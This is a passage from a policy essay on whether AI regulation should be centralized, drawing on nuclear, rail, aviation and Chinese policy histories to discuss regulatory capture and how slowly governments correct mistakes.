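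Safety procedures had become thorough by then. Each morning a train without passengers checked every line, and an inspection train measured the track every ten days. The network grew enormously in the decade that followed, yet no high-speed accident in China came close to Wenzhou's death toll. Chinese high-speed trains carried more than 7 billion passengers in their first ten years, so Wenzhou's 40 deaths amount to one for every 175 million journeys.

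This is a very good record, and it suggests that central direction did not make the programme's early failure unavoidable. It is weaker evidence that no other shared flaw remains, because the network had also run for almost three years without a comparable crash before Wenzhou.

### Which gains needed a central decision?

Central authority alone didn't make construction fast. France was about as centralized when it built the N4 reactors as when it built its first reactors, yet the N4s took twice as long. By then EDF had stopped insisting on fixed designs, and orders had become so rare that the industry stretched them out to preserve jobs and skills. The early reactors benefited from skilled engineers, a proven design and steady orders, and China's railways had much the same advantages.

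Centralization partly explains steady reactor orders, because a government can promise them more credibly when few institutions can block its decisions. Such a government can also impose one standard at once and prevent a single county from stopping a finished plant. But a divided government can still hire good engineers, and several utilities can agree to buy the same reactor. The United States could probably have achieved some of France's speed without centralizing its government to the same degree.

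State capacity tended to limit the damage when something went wrong. EDF had laboratories that could identify the pipes at risk and staff who could replace them. A single standard spread each flaw more widely but made it easier to correct. The lack of local vetoes avoided years of delay, but it left fewer people able to challenge a bad forecast or an untested signal.

An independent safety regulator seems compatible with most of these gains. Grubler found no record of French regulators opposing the bodies that ran the nuclear programme between 1970 and 1999. But by 2022 the French nuclear regulator, ASN, was independent and reviewed the inspection plans of EDF, the utility that still ran every reactor.

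Both countries also borrowed technology that had already been tried elsewhere. France licensed an American reactor, and China bought foreign trains or built them under agreements with foreign firms. The shared flaws appeared in parts the two countries had designed themselves, the pipes of France's later reactors and China's train signalling. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but there has been less time to find the faults in newer designs. A government writing rules for frontier AI models has few well-tested ones to borrow, so its first national standard is likely to be more like the N4, which France designed itself, than the licensed Westinghouse reactor.

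AI could have common-mode failures too. If hospitals, banks and ministries all rely on one model, an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. The developer could correct every copy it hosts within hours, much faster than EDF could replace pipes, but it couldn't correct copies that others had downloaded. A government could get many of the benefits of standardization by requiring all companies to report incidents in the same way. It could still have at least two teams test the most dangerous models by different methods.

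## Who captures a strong regulator?

China's railway ministry had to judge the safety of lines it was also in a hurry to open. Conflicts like this can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry, or a state body that promotes it, steers regulation towards its own interests rather than the public's. The danger grows with a regulator's power, because there is more to gain from influencing an agency that can keep a product off the market.

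### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry might want subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against rival products, or fixed prices. Established firms often prefer limits on new competitors to subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not let in any new major carriers since 1938.

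Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses little. Stigler estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more, about $25 per person. Hardly anyone would campaign over $25, but the oil companies had a lot to gain and were few enough to organize. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to Mancur Olson, an economist who studied why small groups cooperate more easily than large ones.

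Stigler thought researchers should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that an industry can gain from a rule it did nothing to obtain. In 1927, for example, the American radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and scholars later blamed existing stations seeking to keep out competitors. But Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, and that there is no evidence the stations improperly influenced it.

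Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry deliberately worked for this change and plausibly caused much of it.

They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting this standard, though they have doubts even about that case. They admit that such a strict test will miss some real capture, but they consider false accusations the more common mistake.

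They also separate capture that weakens a regulation from capture that makes it worse than useless. Leaving out a cutoff value that they include, the value of a regulation to the public is:

V = B − K − C

Suppose a safety rule prevents $10 billion of harm and costs $4 billion. If lobbyists weaken it so that it prevents only $8 billion of harm, it is still worth having. If it prevents only $3 billion, it costs more than it saves, and the government should replace or abolish it. Moss and Carpenter call the first case "weak capture" and the second "strong capture". They suspect strong capture is rare, and they think companies now try to loosen rules more often than they use them to keep out competitors.

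### Firms, ministries and rulers

Most research on capture is about firms, which can offer officials jobs, fund election campaigns, or supply most of the information that officials see. Regulators may also come to share an industry's outlook and believe that policies that help the industry help everyone.

The case of China's railways suggests that a ministry promoting an industry can capture a regulator without any help from firms. Legislators sometimes create a conflict like this. Moss and Carpenter describe research on the Minerals Management Service, the agency widely blamed after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The research found that pro-industry pressure also came from voters and from elected politicians who had given the agency conflicting aims.

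A ruling group might use a regulator to protect its own position, for instance by licensing only AI systems that avoid criticizing it or that its allies own. Researchers have studied this kind of capture much less. Carpenter and Moss discuss a 2002 study that concluded that politicians and bureaucrats seemed to benefit most from strict limits on starting a business, but they think it relied too heavily on broad comparisons between countries. Their own test for capture would be hard to apply here, because a ruling group can declare that its interests are the public's.

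The remedies also differ. Moving a safety agency out of a ministry that promotes the industry does little to prevent capture by a ruling group that appoints the heads of both.

### One regulator or many?

Lobbyists who win over a single national regulator gain influence over the rules for the whole country. Moss and Carpenter summarize an argument by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort that dividing oversight of an industry among several regulators makes capture harder. Each regulator then has only part of the information about a company, so it has less to offer in a corrupt deal, and the company has to make more deals.

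How much dividing authority among states protects against capture depends on how many state regulators a company needs to win over. Suppose winning over a national agency costs $30 million and winning over each of ten state agencies costs $6 million. A company that needs a favourable rule in every state has to spend $60 million, twice the cost of winning over the national agency. But if approval in one state lets it sell software everywhere, the company needs to spend only $6 million, and it can choose the state where officials are most willing.

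Some of Stigler's own evidence concerns small regulators. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler estimated this equation for four-wheeled trucks in the 48 states:

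W = 12.28 + 0.034T + 0.029H + 0.264R

W is the weight limit in thousands of pounds, T is the number of trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers, H is the average length of a railway freight haul in miles, and R is the percentage of roads with a good surface. Trucks were less of a threat to the railways where hauls were longer, and the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average haul. The equation accounts for half of the variation between states. This result fits Stigler's theory, though by the standard of Carpenter and Moss he would still have to show what the railways did to get these limits. The influence of farmers also shows that the railways faced another powerful group.

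Small regulators may also know less. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who argues that in very complex industries even honest regulators can fail because they don't understand what they are regulating. Splitting such a regulator into several would leave each with fewer experts and could make them all more dependent on the industry.

### Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI and promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to find out why. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and concluded that the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture.

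The commission found that TEPCO and its regulators had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all power to the plant. Regulators had also told power companies they need not prepare for a long blackout, then asked the companies to write the justification. TEPCO worried that new safety rules would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it fought the rules through the industry's trade association. Carpenter and Moss look for this sort of deliberate action.

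The Fukushima commission called the nuclear accident "man-made". It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and traced the root causes to how they were organized rather than to any individual's incompetence, according to beSpacific's *Report*. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) that Japan's pursuit of energy security had made nuclear power "an unstoppable force", and that the same bureaucracy both promoted and regulated it. He also blamed Japanese culture, including its "reflexive obedience". This cultural explanation is hard to test, and the United States has had similar regulatory failures without that culture.

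The Diet had passed a law to replace NISA two weeks before the commission reported. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 under the environment ministry, with five commissioners whom ministers cannot instruct. The law also restricted the authority's staff from returning to jobs in ministries that promote nuclear power, since officials who expect to go back have a reason not to offend those ministries. In 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath it. One refusal is limited evidence, but given NISA's record, it is hard to imagine NISA doing the same.

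### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, was not part of a ministry that sold aircraft, and Congress had removed the promotion of aviation from its mission in 1996. But the FAA lets manufacturers do much of the checking, and some Boeing employees did certification work on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on readings from only one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor set it off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

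The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. It blamed poor technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Boeing and the FAA replied that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as proof that the rules were inadequate, since two planes of a model that met them had crashed within five months. The committee's Democratic staff alone wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own documents.

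According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Boeing did not tell pilots that MCAS existed. It also concealed from the FAA a test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a reaction time of four seconds. But deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) offers better evidence of capture. It reports the finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In one case, the experts had warned that fragments from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable.

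Other countries' regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval, so its mistake spread well beyond the United States. But they could also ground the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. China did so the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most of the world. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and gave the agency more control over which of the manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf.

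### Independence and capacity

A regulator can fail because its staff don't see a danger, or because they see it and someone stops them from acting. Better engineers and a right to see test data help with the first problem. The second calls for legal independence, protection for staff who object, and published reasons whenever managers overrule them.

Fukushima looks mainly like a failure of independence, since regulators knew about the tsunami risk and didn't act on it. Hiring more engineers would have helped little if they still reported to METI. The FAA's failure over MCAS looks more like a lack of capacity, because the agency depended on Boeing for information that Boeing withheld. Its staff still wouldn't have known about the failed test if the agency had been more independent on paper.

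The cases overlap, however. The Fukushima commission also found that the Japanese regulators' lack of expertise had helped the industry capture them. The FAA's experts, by contrast, understood the danger to the rudder cable, but their managers overruled them. Capacity can also support independence. Moss and Carpenter cite a comparison of American agencies in which three public health agencies that had built up their own scientific expertise were more independent of the industries they regulated than the firearms bureau was of gun dealers.

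Neither failure came from centralization alone. Japan's nuclear regulator and the FAA were both central regulators, but the United States has many veto players, and that did not stop Boeing from checking much of its own work.

### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy by then, though many were worried about how much influence they had. They were asked how companies were trying to shape policy:

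| Way of influencing policy | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Deciding which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influencing academics, for example through funding | 10 |
| Choosing what information to release | 9 |
| Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

One common tactic was to argue that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Another was to move the discussion to technical details that companies knew much better than officials. One expert compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

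The experts mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the kind of capture Stigler would have expected, in which companies use regulation against competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered because the cost of training a model, which could reach a billion dollars, already kept most newcomers out.

Wei and colleagues didn't interview anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI, and few AI laws were in force at the time. Their study shows what outsiders saw companies trying to do, but it can't show how often the companies succeeded. More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that companies' influence over regulation is a growing threat to the rule of law.

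Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this concern with 2,664 public comments on 40 American policy proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, whereas they should have contained more if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

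This is reassuring about public comments, but a company that can meet a regulator privately has less need to put its best evidence in a public file. Tran and colleagues also note earlier findings that comments from businesses and other well-resourced groups have had disproportionate influence on final rules, so the number of citations is a poor measure of influence.

### Would a central AI regulator become a chokepoint?

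In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) worries less about AI companies than about the other groups that might lobby a central regulator. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, bankers and journalists, who belong to some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. Ball argues that a general-purpose AI regulator would give all of them one legal "chokepoint" for slowing the technology down. For example, they might ask it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle these conflicts openly.

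Ball also doubts that the American government would run the regulator well. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, has had bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computers. He would instead let the government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

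The chokepoint argument is strongest against a regulator with a very broad mandate. An agency that could only test frontier models for catastrophic dangers would have little to offer a lawyers' association. Groups can also get what they want without a central regulator, and Ball's example of a rule on professional review comes from a Nevada Senate bill. He accepts that any form of AI regulation would face some of this pressure.

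Having many lobbies may help prevent capture. Moss and Carpenter favour exposing regulators to a wide range of interests, because opponents can challenge an industry's claims. A regulator that hears from both AI companies and teachers is harder for either to control, although it may block useful products to avoid conflict.

Private certifiers can also be captured. If developers can choose their certifier, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one, much as a state with tough rules may lose companies to its neighbours. Ball proposes safeguards against this, including government oversight of the certifiers. But the officials would need enough expertise to notice a bad certificate, and the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests this is difficult when somebody else does the detailed checking.

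### When companies help to regulate

*Techno-Federalism* (Wu, 2025) argues that technology companies already act as co-regulators in both the United States and China. They supply and control access to systems that governments want to use, so officials have to take their wishes into account. They can also exploit local protectionism and differences between local rules. National pre-emption would remove some of those differences, but it would also make the national rule more valuable to capture.

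If Wu is right, centralization offers less protection from industry influence than the contrast between China and the United States suggests. Authority over AI is more centralized in China, but local governments still carry out much of the policy, and they need companies' help to do it. A company can still act as a co-regulator without capturing the regulator. It may help write a sensible standard, and its influence depends partly on whether the government could overrule it.

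Governments with little expertise have few alternatives to asking companies for help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. McCarty argues that relying on an industry's knowledge can still be better for the public than banning its products or leaving them unregulated. Wei and colleagues likewise consider some company participation unavoidable and useful.

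Both points can be true, but a government can reduce its dependence on the industry it regulates. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and funding AI research from sources other than the companies. McCarty recommends creating careers for specialists outside the regulated industry, so that an official who expects to need a new job in two years can find one elsewhere.

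## Do centralized states correct their mistakes more slowly?

Even an honest and expert regulator will sometimes be wrong, so it matters how long its mistakes last. Error lock-in occurs when a mistaken policy persists after evidence against it is available. A government with a single veto player can repeal a bad rule quickly, but only if it learns of the mistake and is willing to admit it.

### How bad news gets lost

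A central government relies on local officials, whose promotions it controls, to report how its policies are working. Suppose news of a failed harvest has to pass through a commune, a county, a prefecture and a province on its way to the capital, and each passes on bad news 70% of the time. News of only 24% of the failures then reaches the capital. This can happen even if the leader wants the truth.

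The leader of a centralized state often doesn't correct a mistaken policy because he has staked his authority on it. In July 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao Zedong criticizing the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivize farming and industrialize rapidly. Mao dismissed Peng and began a purge of officials who shared Peng's views. After that, officials who reported poor harvests seemed to be siding with him.

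A single national rule also leaves voters with no domestic alternative to compare it with, so they have to look abroad. If one American state regulates badly, its voters can see how neighbouring states are doing.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) uses satellite measurements of light at night to check official growth figures. Brightness tends to rise with economic activity, and governments can't easily fake it. Martinez compared brightness with official GDP in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

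The gap remained when Martinez adjusted for economic structure and level of development, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Those adjustments test whether growth in autocracies produces less light, for instance because it comes from different industries. In an interview, the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he says autocracies exaggerate public investment and government spending but avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade, a pattern that differences in street lighting would not explain.

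The result weakens some of the evidence in favour of autocracies. If the 2.31% average that Blattman and colleagues reported for institutionalized autocracies is 35% too high, the true figure is about 1.7%, well below the democracies' 2.4%. Similarly, an AI regulator that reports to a powerful minister will probably be accurate about how many models are on sale, which anyone can count, but less accurate about safety tests that only it can run.

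### The famine of 1959 to 1961

China's Great Famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, more than any other famine in history. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, show that the countryside as a whole had enough food to prevent it. After the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day. Meng and colleagues estimate that a population with that mix of adults and children needed about 800 to avoid mass deaths and about 1,900 for heavy work and healthy growth.

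Some places must therefore have had far less than the average. Death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person, but only in the famine years.

Meng and colleagues trace this to how the government collected grain. It aimed to leave rural workers enough to live and work on and to take the rest, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It also fixed each region's quota in advance, on the basis of past harvests, and could not easily change it afterwards. The following figures are invented, but the 15% fall is about what happened to grain output per person in 1959:

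| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 240 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 200 | 40 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 204 |
| Left to eat | 140 | 164 |

The productive region grows much more food but ends up with less. If the government had applied its planned proportion to the actual harvest instead of the expected one, both regions would have kept 170 kg.

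To test this, Meng and colleagues estimated how far each province's harvest fell short of what planners would have expected. They calculated output from the weather, the suitability of the land and similar data, because officials had inflated the harvest figures at the time. More people died where the shortfall was larger. In a rough calculation, the fixed quotas explain 32% to 43% of the deaths. Other causes include the zeal of some provincial leaders, who took more grain than they had to.

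Peasants had no way to correct the mistake themselves, because the government had banned private grain stores and markets and stopped people from leaving. The government did not begin to respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when a large share of the deaths had already occurred. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside. It used up 30 million tons of reserves, and China went from exporting grain to importing it. The government could have sent much of that grain earlier.

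Meng and colleagues partly blame the famine on weak state capacity, because poor communications made it hard to adjust a quota once the harvest was in. A government with better statistics would have known sooner which regions were short, but it might still have done nothing, given what had just happened to Peng. The government did eventually learn, cutting the share of grain it took from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% in 1965, and China has not had a famine since.

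### A policy that spoiled its own evidence

The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), traces China's one-child policy to a mathematical model by Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, a group that had warned of global overpopulation. Between 1978 and 1980 he persuaded China's leaders that limiting almost every couple to one child was the only solution. The country's social scientists urged more caution, but they had neither computer projections nor the prestige of the weapons programme.

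China's fertility had already fallen from about six children per woman in 1970 to under three in 1978, during a campaign for later marriage and fewer births. Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, built a "synthetic China" without these policies and concluded that fertility would have followed much the same path if the government had kept the milder rules of the 1970s. That conclusion is disputed. Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, cite a study that attributes nearly half of the 1990s decline to tougher enforcement.

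The government did respond quickly to resistance it could see. Many rural families refused to stop at one child, and in 1984, less than four years after the policy began, the government allowed some of them a second. It was much slower to notice that fertility had fallen too far, which nobody was protesting.

China's enforcement of its birth limits made it harder to notice how far fertility had fallen. From 1991, local officials who missed their birth targets could not be promoted, and fines for extra births rose steeply, so both officials and parents had reasons to hide children. Government surveys in 1991 and 1992 found fertility of 1.65 and 1.52 children per woman, far below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. Most scholars assumed that people were concealing births, and the government used an estimate of about 1.8 for years.

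In 2004 the demographer Zhigang Guo used the 2000 census to argue that China's fertility had fallen below 1.5 births per woman by the late 1990s. Most Chinese demographers disagreed, though later estimates based on the 2020 census support him. Also in 2004, scholars made the first of three collective appeals to relax the one-child policy, according to *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016). But the government had written the policy into law in 2002, and in 2007 an official research group was still warning that births could rebound.

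China's 2010 census confirmed that fertility was very low. Yet in 2013 the government allowed a second child only to couples in which one partner was an only child. According to Guo and colleagues, the government was influenced by a forecast that allowing all couples two children could lead to almost 50 million births in a single year. By August 2015, only about 15% of the couples who qualified had applied. The government then extended the two-child limit to everyone from 2016, and about 18 million babies were born that year.

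Guo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues think the change to China's one-child policy came at least ten years late. Wang and colleagues blame the delay on leaders who had made population control part of their claim to rule, and on the entrenched bureaucracy that enforced it. The policy began to end in March 2013, when the government merged the family planning commission with the health ministry. An agency like the commission can slow a reform much as a veto player would, though China's leadership can abolish it.

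Central power wasn't the only cause of the delay, because the experts were divided and many of them were wrong. But a government that had punished officials for births should have been less sure of its birth statistics. The policy did enormous harm. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations, many of them against the patient's will. Repeal hasn't undone the policy's effects. Many people who grew up as only children want small families, and there were fewer than 8 million births in 2025.

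### Zero-COVID and the sudden exit

China's zero-COVID policy lasted from 23 January 2020 to 6 December 2022. Mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns kept the virus rare while most of the world suffered repeated waves. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses internet searches about mourning and funerals to estimate deaths, because official figures were unreliable. It estimates that the policy saved about 1.48 million lives over 35 months.

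By the spring of 2022 the policy was failing. The Omicron variant spread so easily that the government confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. China's own vaccines also worked less well against it. The government needed to get the elderly vaccinated and then open up gradually. Instead, in May, the Party's top leaders told officials to fight anyone who doubted the policy. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* cites a 2022 model by Cai and colleagues that forecast about 1.5 million deaths if China opened at its existing level of vaccination.

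In late November people protested in several large cities, and within two weeks the government dropped most of its controls. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*, a systematic review, found four national estimates of the excess deaths that followed, ranging from 0.71 to 1.87 million. The highest comes from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) and covers only people aged 30 and over in the first two months. The paper extrapolates from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches, so its figure is very uncertain.

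The study of mourning searches estimates that about 767,000 lives were saved, after subtracting the deaths in the exit wave. Using Xiao and colleagues' estimate of those deaths instead would give a net loss of about 400,000 lives, though combining figures from different methods is crude.

Even the highest estimate amounts to about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people. The United States, the most prominent divided government, had recorded about 3.3 COVID deaths per 1,000 by then, so China did much better overall. It failed in the last year, when it had time to prepare an exit and a forecast of what would happen without one. Its centralized power allowed it to reverse the policy in two weeks, before the country was ready.

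### China tests more policies than almost anyone

Despite these three disasters, the Chinese government does test its policies, and it has run one of the largest programmes of policy trials in the world. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called its method "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments try out policies, often with encouragement from the centre, and national leaders decide which ones to spread to the rest of the country.

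Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, argues that policy experimentation produced transformative change even in a rigid bureaucracy and against strong political opposition. It worked best where political elites could profit from the new businesses that reform made possible. It largely failed to provide social goods, which he thinks would have required both active public supervision and strict central enforcement. Safety from AI looks more like a social good than a profitable new industry.

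Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, examined how well China tests policies. They used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020. About 46% of the completed experiments never became national policy. This is strong evidence that a centralized government can abandon its own proposals, although it usually does so by quietly letting a trial lapse.

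The lessons the government drew were less reliable. Its own guidance called for representative test sites, but about 81% of the experiments used sites that were richer on average than the places left out. Suppose a quarter of counties are rich, and a reform raises incomes by 4% in those counties and not at all in the others. A trial held only in rich counties would show a 4% gain, but the average gain across all counties would be 1%.

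Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to politicians who were keen to take part because they hoped for promotion, and to ministers who favoured places where they had connections. Local governments chosen as test sites spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested, but didn't keep this up when the policy went national. The central government did not fully account for any of this. It was more likely to adopt a policy if the test sites received unexpected income from selling land during the trial, even though that income was unrelated to whether the policy worked. Wang and Yang note that the American states that lead in adopting new policies are much less unusual than China's test sites.

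The number of new policy experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020. *Policy experimentation under pressure in contemporary China* questions whether experimentation has necessarily declined under Xi Jinping. It argues, based on two cities' efforts to attract foreign investment, that experimenting has become an obligation. A mayor who has to experiment may be even less willing to report a failure.

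### Old rules in divided governments

In divided governments, by contrast, many people may know that a rule is bad and still be unable to remove it. In *Kludgeocracy in America* (2013), the political scientist Steven Teles describes the result in the United States as a buildup of kludges, clumsy patches that get a system working again without fixing the underlying problem. Everyone in Congress with the power to block a bill can demand something for letting it pass, he argues, and adding a programme is easier than replacing one. After decades of such additions, an American family that wants help paying for college has to choose among grants, loans, tax credits and special savings accounts.

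In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, describes her work in 2020 with California's unemployment office, which had a backlog of more than a million claims. The office's rules had piled up over decades, and an employee who had worked there for 17 years kept apologizing for not knowing the answers because he was new. Pahlka thinks many such procedures began as reasonable responses to an audit, a lawsuit or a scandal. If so, accountability can also make a government rigid, because officials are more likely to get into trouble for skipping a step than for keeping a useless one.

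A food safety law shows how long a technical rule can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. In 1958 Congress added the Delaney clause to American food law, banning any additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Laboratories could then detect only fairly large traces. By the 1970s they could detect amounts thousands of times smaller, and the clause began to prohibit additives whose risks were too small to matter.

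The agencies saw the problem and tried to fix it. In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration approved two dyes, estimating that one carried a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 19 billion. An appeals court ruled the next year that the law allowed no exceptions. That same year, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the clause was keeping newer, safer pesticides off the market while older, more dangerous ones stayed on. The Environmental Protection Agency began to ignore negligible risks from pesticides in 1988, but another court stopped it in 1992.

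Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996, with no votes against the change in the House. It could have done so years earlier, but farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups had wanted different rules to replace the clause for pesticides. The 1992 ruling threatened dozens of pesticides that farmers relied on, which made the existing law worse for the people who had been blocking a compromise. This fits Tsebelis's theory of veto players. The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to ban a red dye that causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said this happens through a process that does not occur in humans.

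### Learning late and acting late

The time a mistake lasts can be split into two parts:

D = L + A

L is the time the officials in charge take to accept that a policy is failing, and A is the time from then until the policy changes. The dates below are approximate, especially in the third column, because outsiders can only guess when officials privately accepted that a policy was failing.

| Policy | Began to fail | Officials accepted this | Policy changed |
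|---|---|---|---|
| China's grain quotas | Autumn 1959 | Summer 1960 | 1960 to 1961 |
| China's one-child policy | Early 1990s | About 2011 | 2013 to 2015 |
| Zero-COVID | Spring 2022 | November 2022 | December 2022 |
| Delaney clause on pesticides | 1970s | 1988 | 1996 |

In the Chinese cases, most of the delay came before officials accepted the problem. American regulators also took years to respond to better laboratory instruments, but then needed eight more because they couldn't change the law themselves. These are four well-known failures, so they can't show which kind of government is faster on average. Centralized governments are not always slow, since China's regulators have revised AI rules within months. Singapore, however, kept its overpriced road licence for years, largely because its officials didn't consider it a mistake.

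How long a mistake lasts is also a poor guide to the damage it does. The famine killed millions of people in about a year, while eight years of the Delaney clause probably did modest harm. The famine was so deadly because one decision controlled everyone's food and left no other source. By the same reasoning, a central AI rule is most dangerous where people have no way around it and the central government can't easily see its failures.

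### Too early to know, too late to change

Both kinds of delay are worse for a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a government could easily redirect it but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British commission on the motor car that worried most about the dust cars raised from unpaved roads.

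In the equation, A grows as L grows. Suppose an AI tool for screening patients turns out to miss a common illness. After six months, ten hospitals could go back to their old methods within weeks. After six years, hospitals may have dismissed the staff who knew those methods, and the developer will have customers and investors to defend it.

A centralized government can more easily change a technology already in use, because it can overrule the interests that resist the change. It can force a change on hospitals that a divided legislature would argue about for years. But it can also make the problem worse by spreading a technology across the whole country before anyone knows its faults, as France did with its later reactors. It most needs early warnings from people whose careers don't depend on good news.

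A divided government is more likely to get those warnings, from reporters, courts or a state that tried something different. However, it has to reach agreement early, when the evidence is weakest and everyone who can block a law has a defensible reason to wait. If it waits for proof, the companies that profit from the technology will have become another group it has to satisfy. Its best chance is often to pass a modest rule early that an agency can tighten or relax without returning to the legislature. The Delaney clause did not allow such adjustments, and for nearly forty years regulators had to treat any detectable trace of a carcinogenic pesticide in processed food as too much.

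Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily monitor and reverse, and to be wary of technologies that took a long time to build or only worked on a large scale. A government can drop an incident-reporting requirement the day after imposing it, but it can't easily reverse a decision to let a developer release a dangerous model for anyone to download.

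## What happens when a capable administration is weakly accountable?

A government can learn that it is harming people and carry on anyway. Whether those people can stop it and get compensation depends on how accountable the government is. Two of the worst failures of automated government happened in Australia and the Netherlands, although both countries have capable administrations, free elections and independent courts.

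### Robodebt

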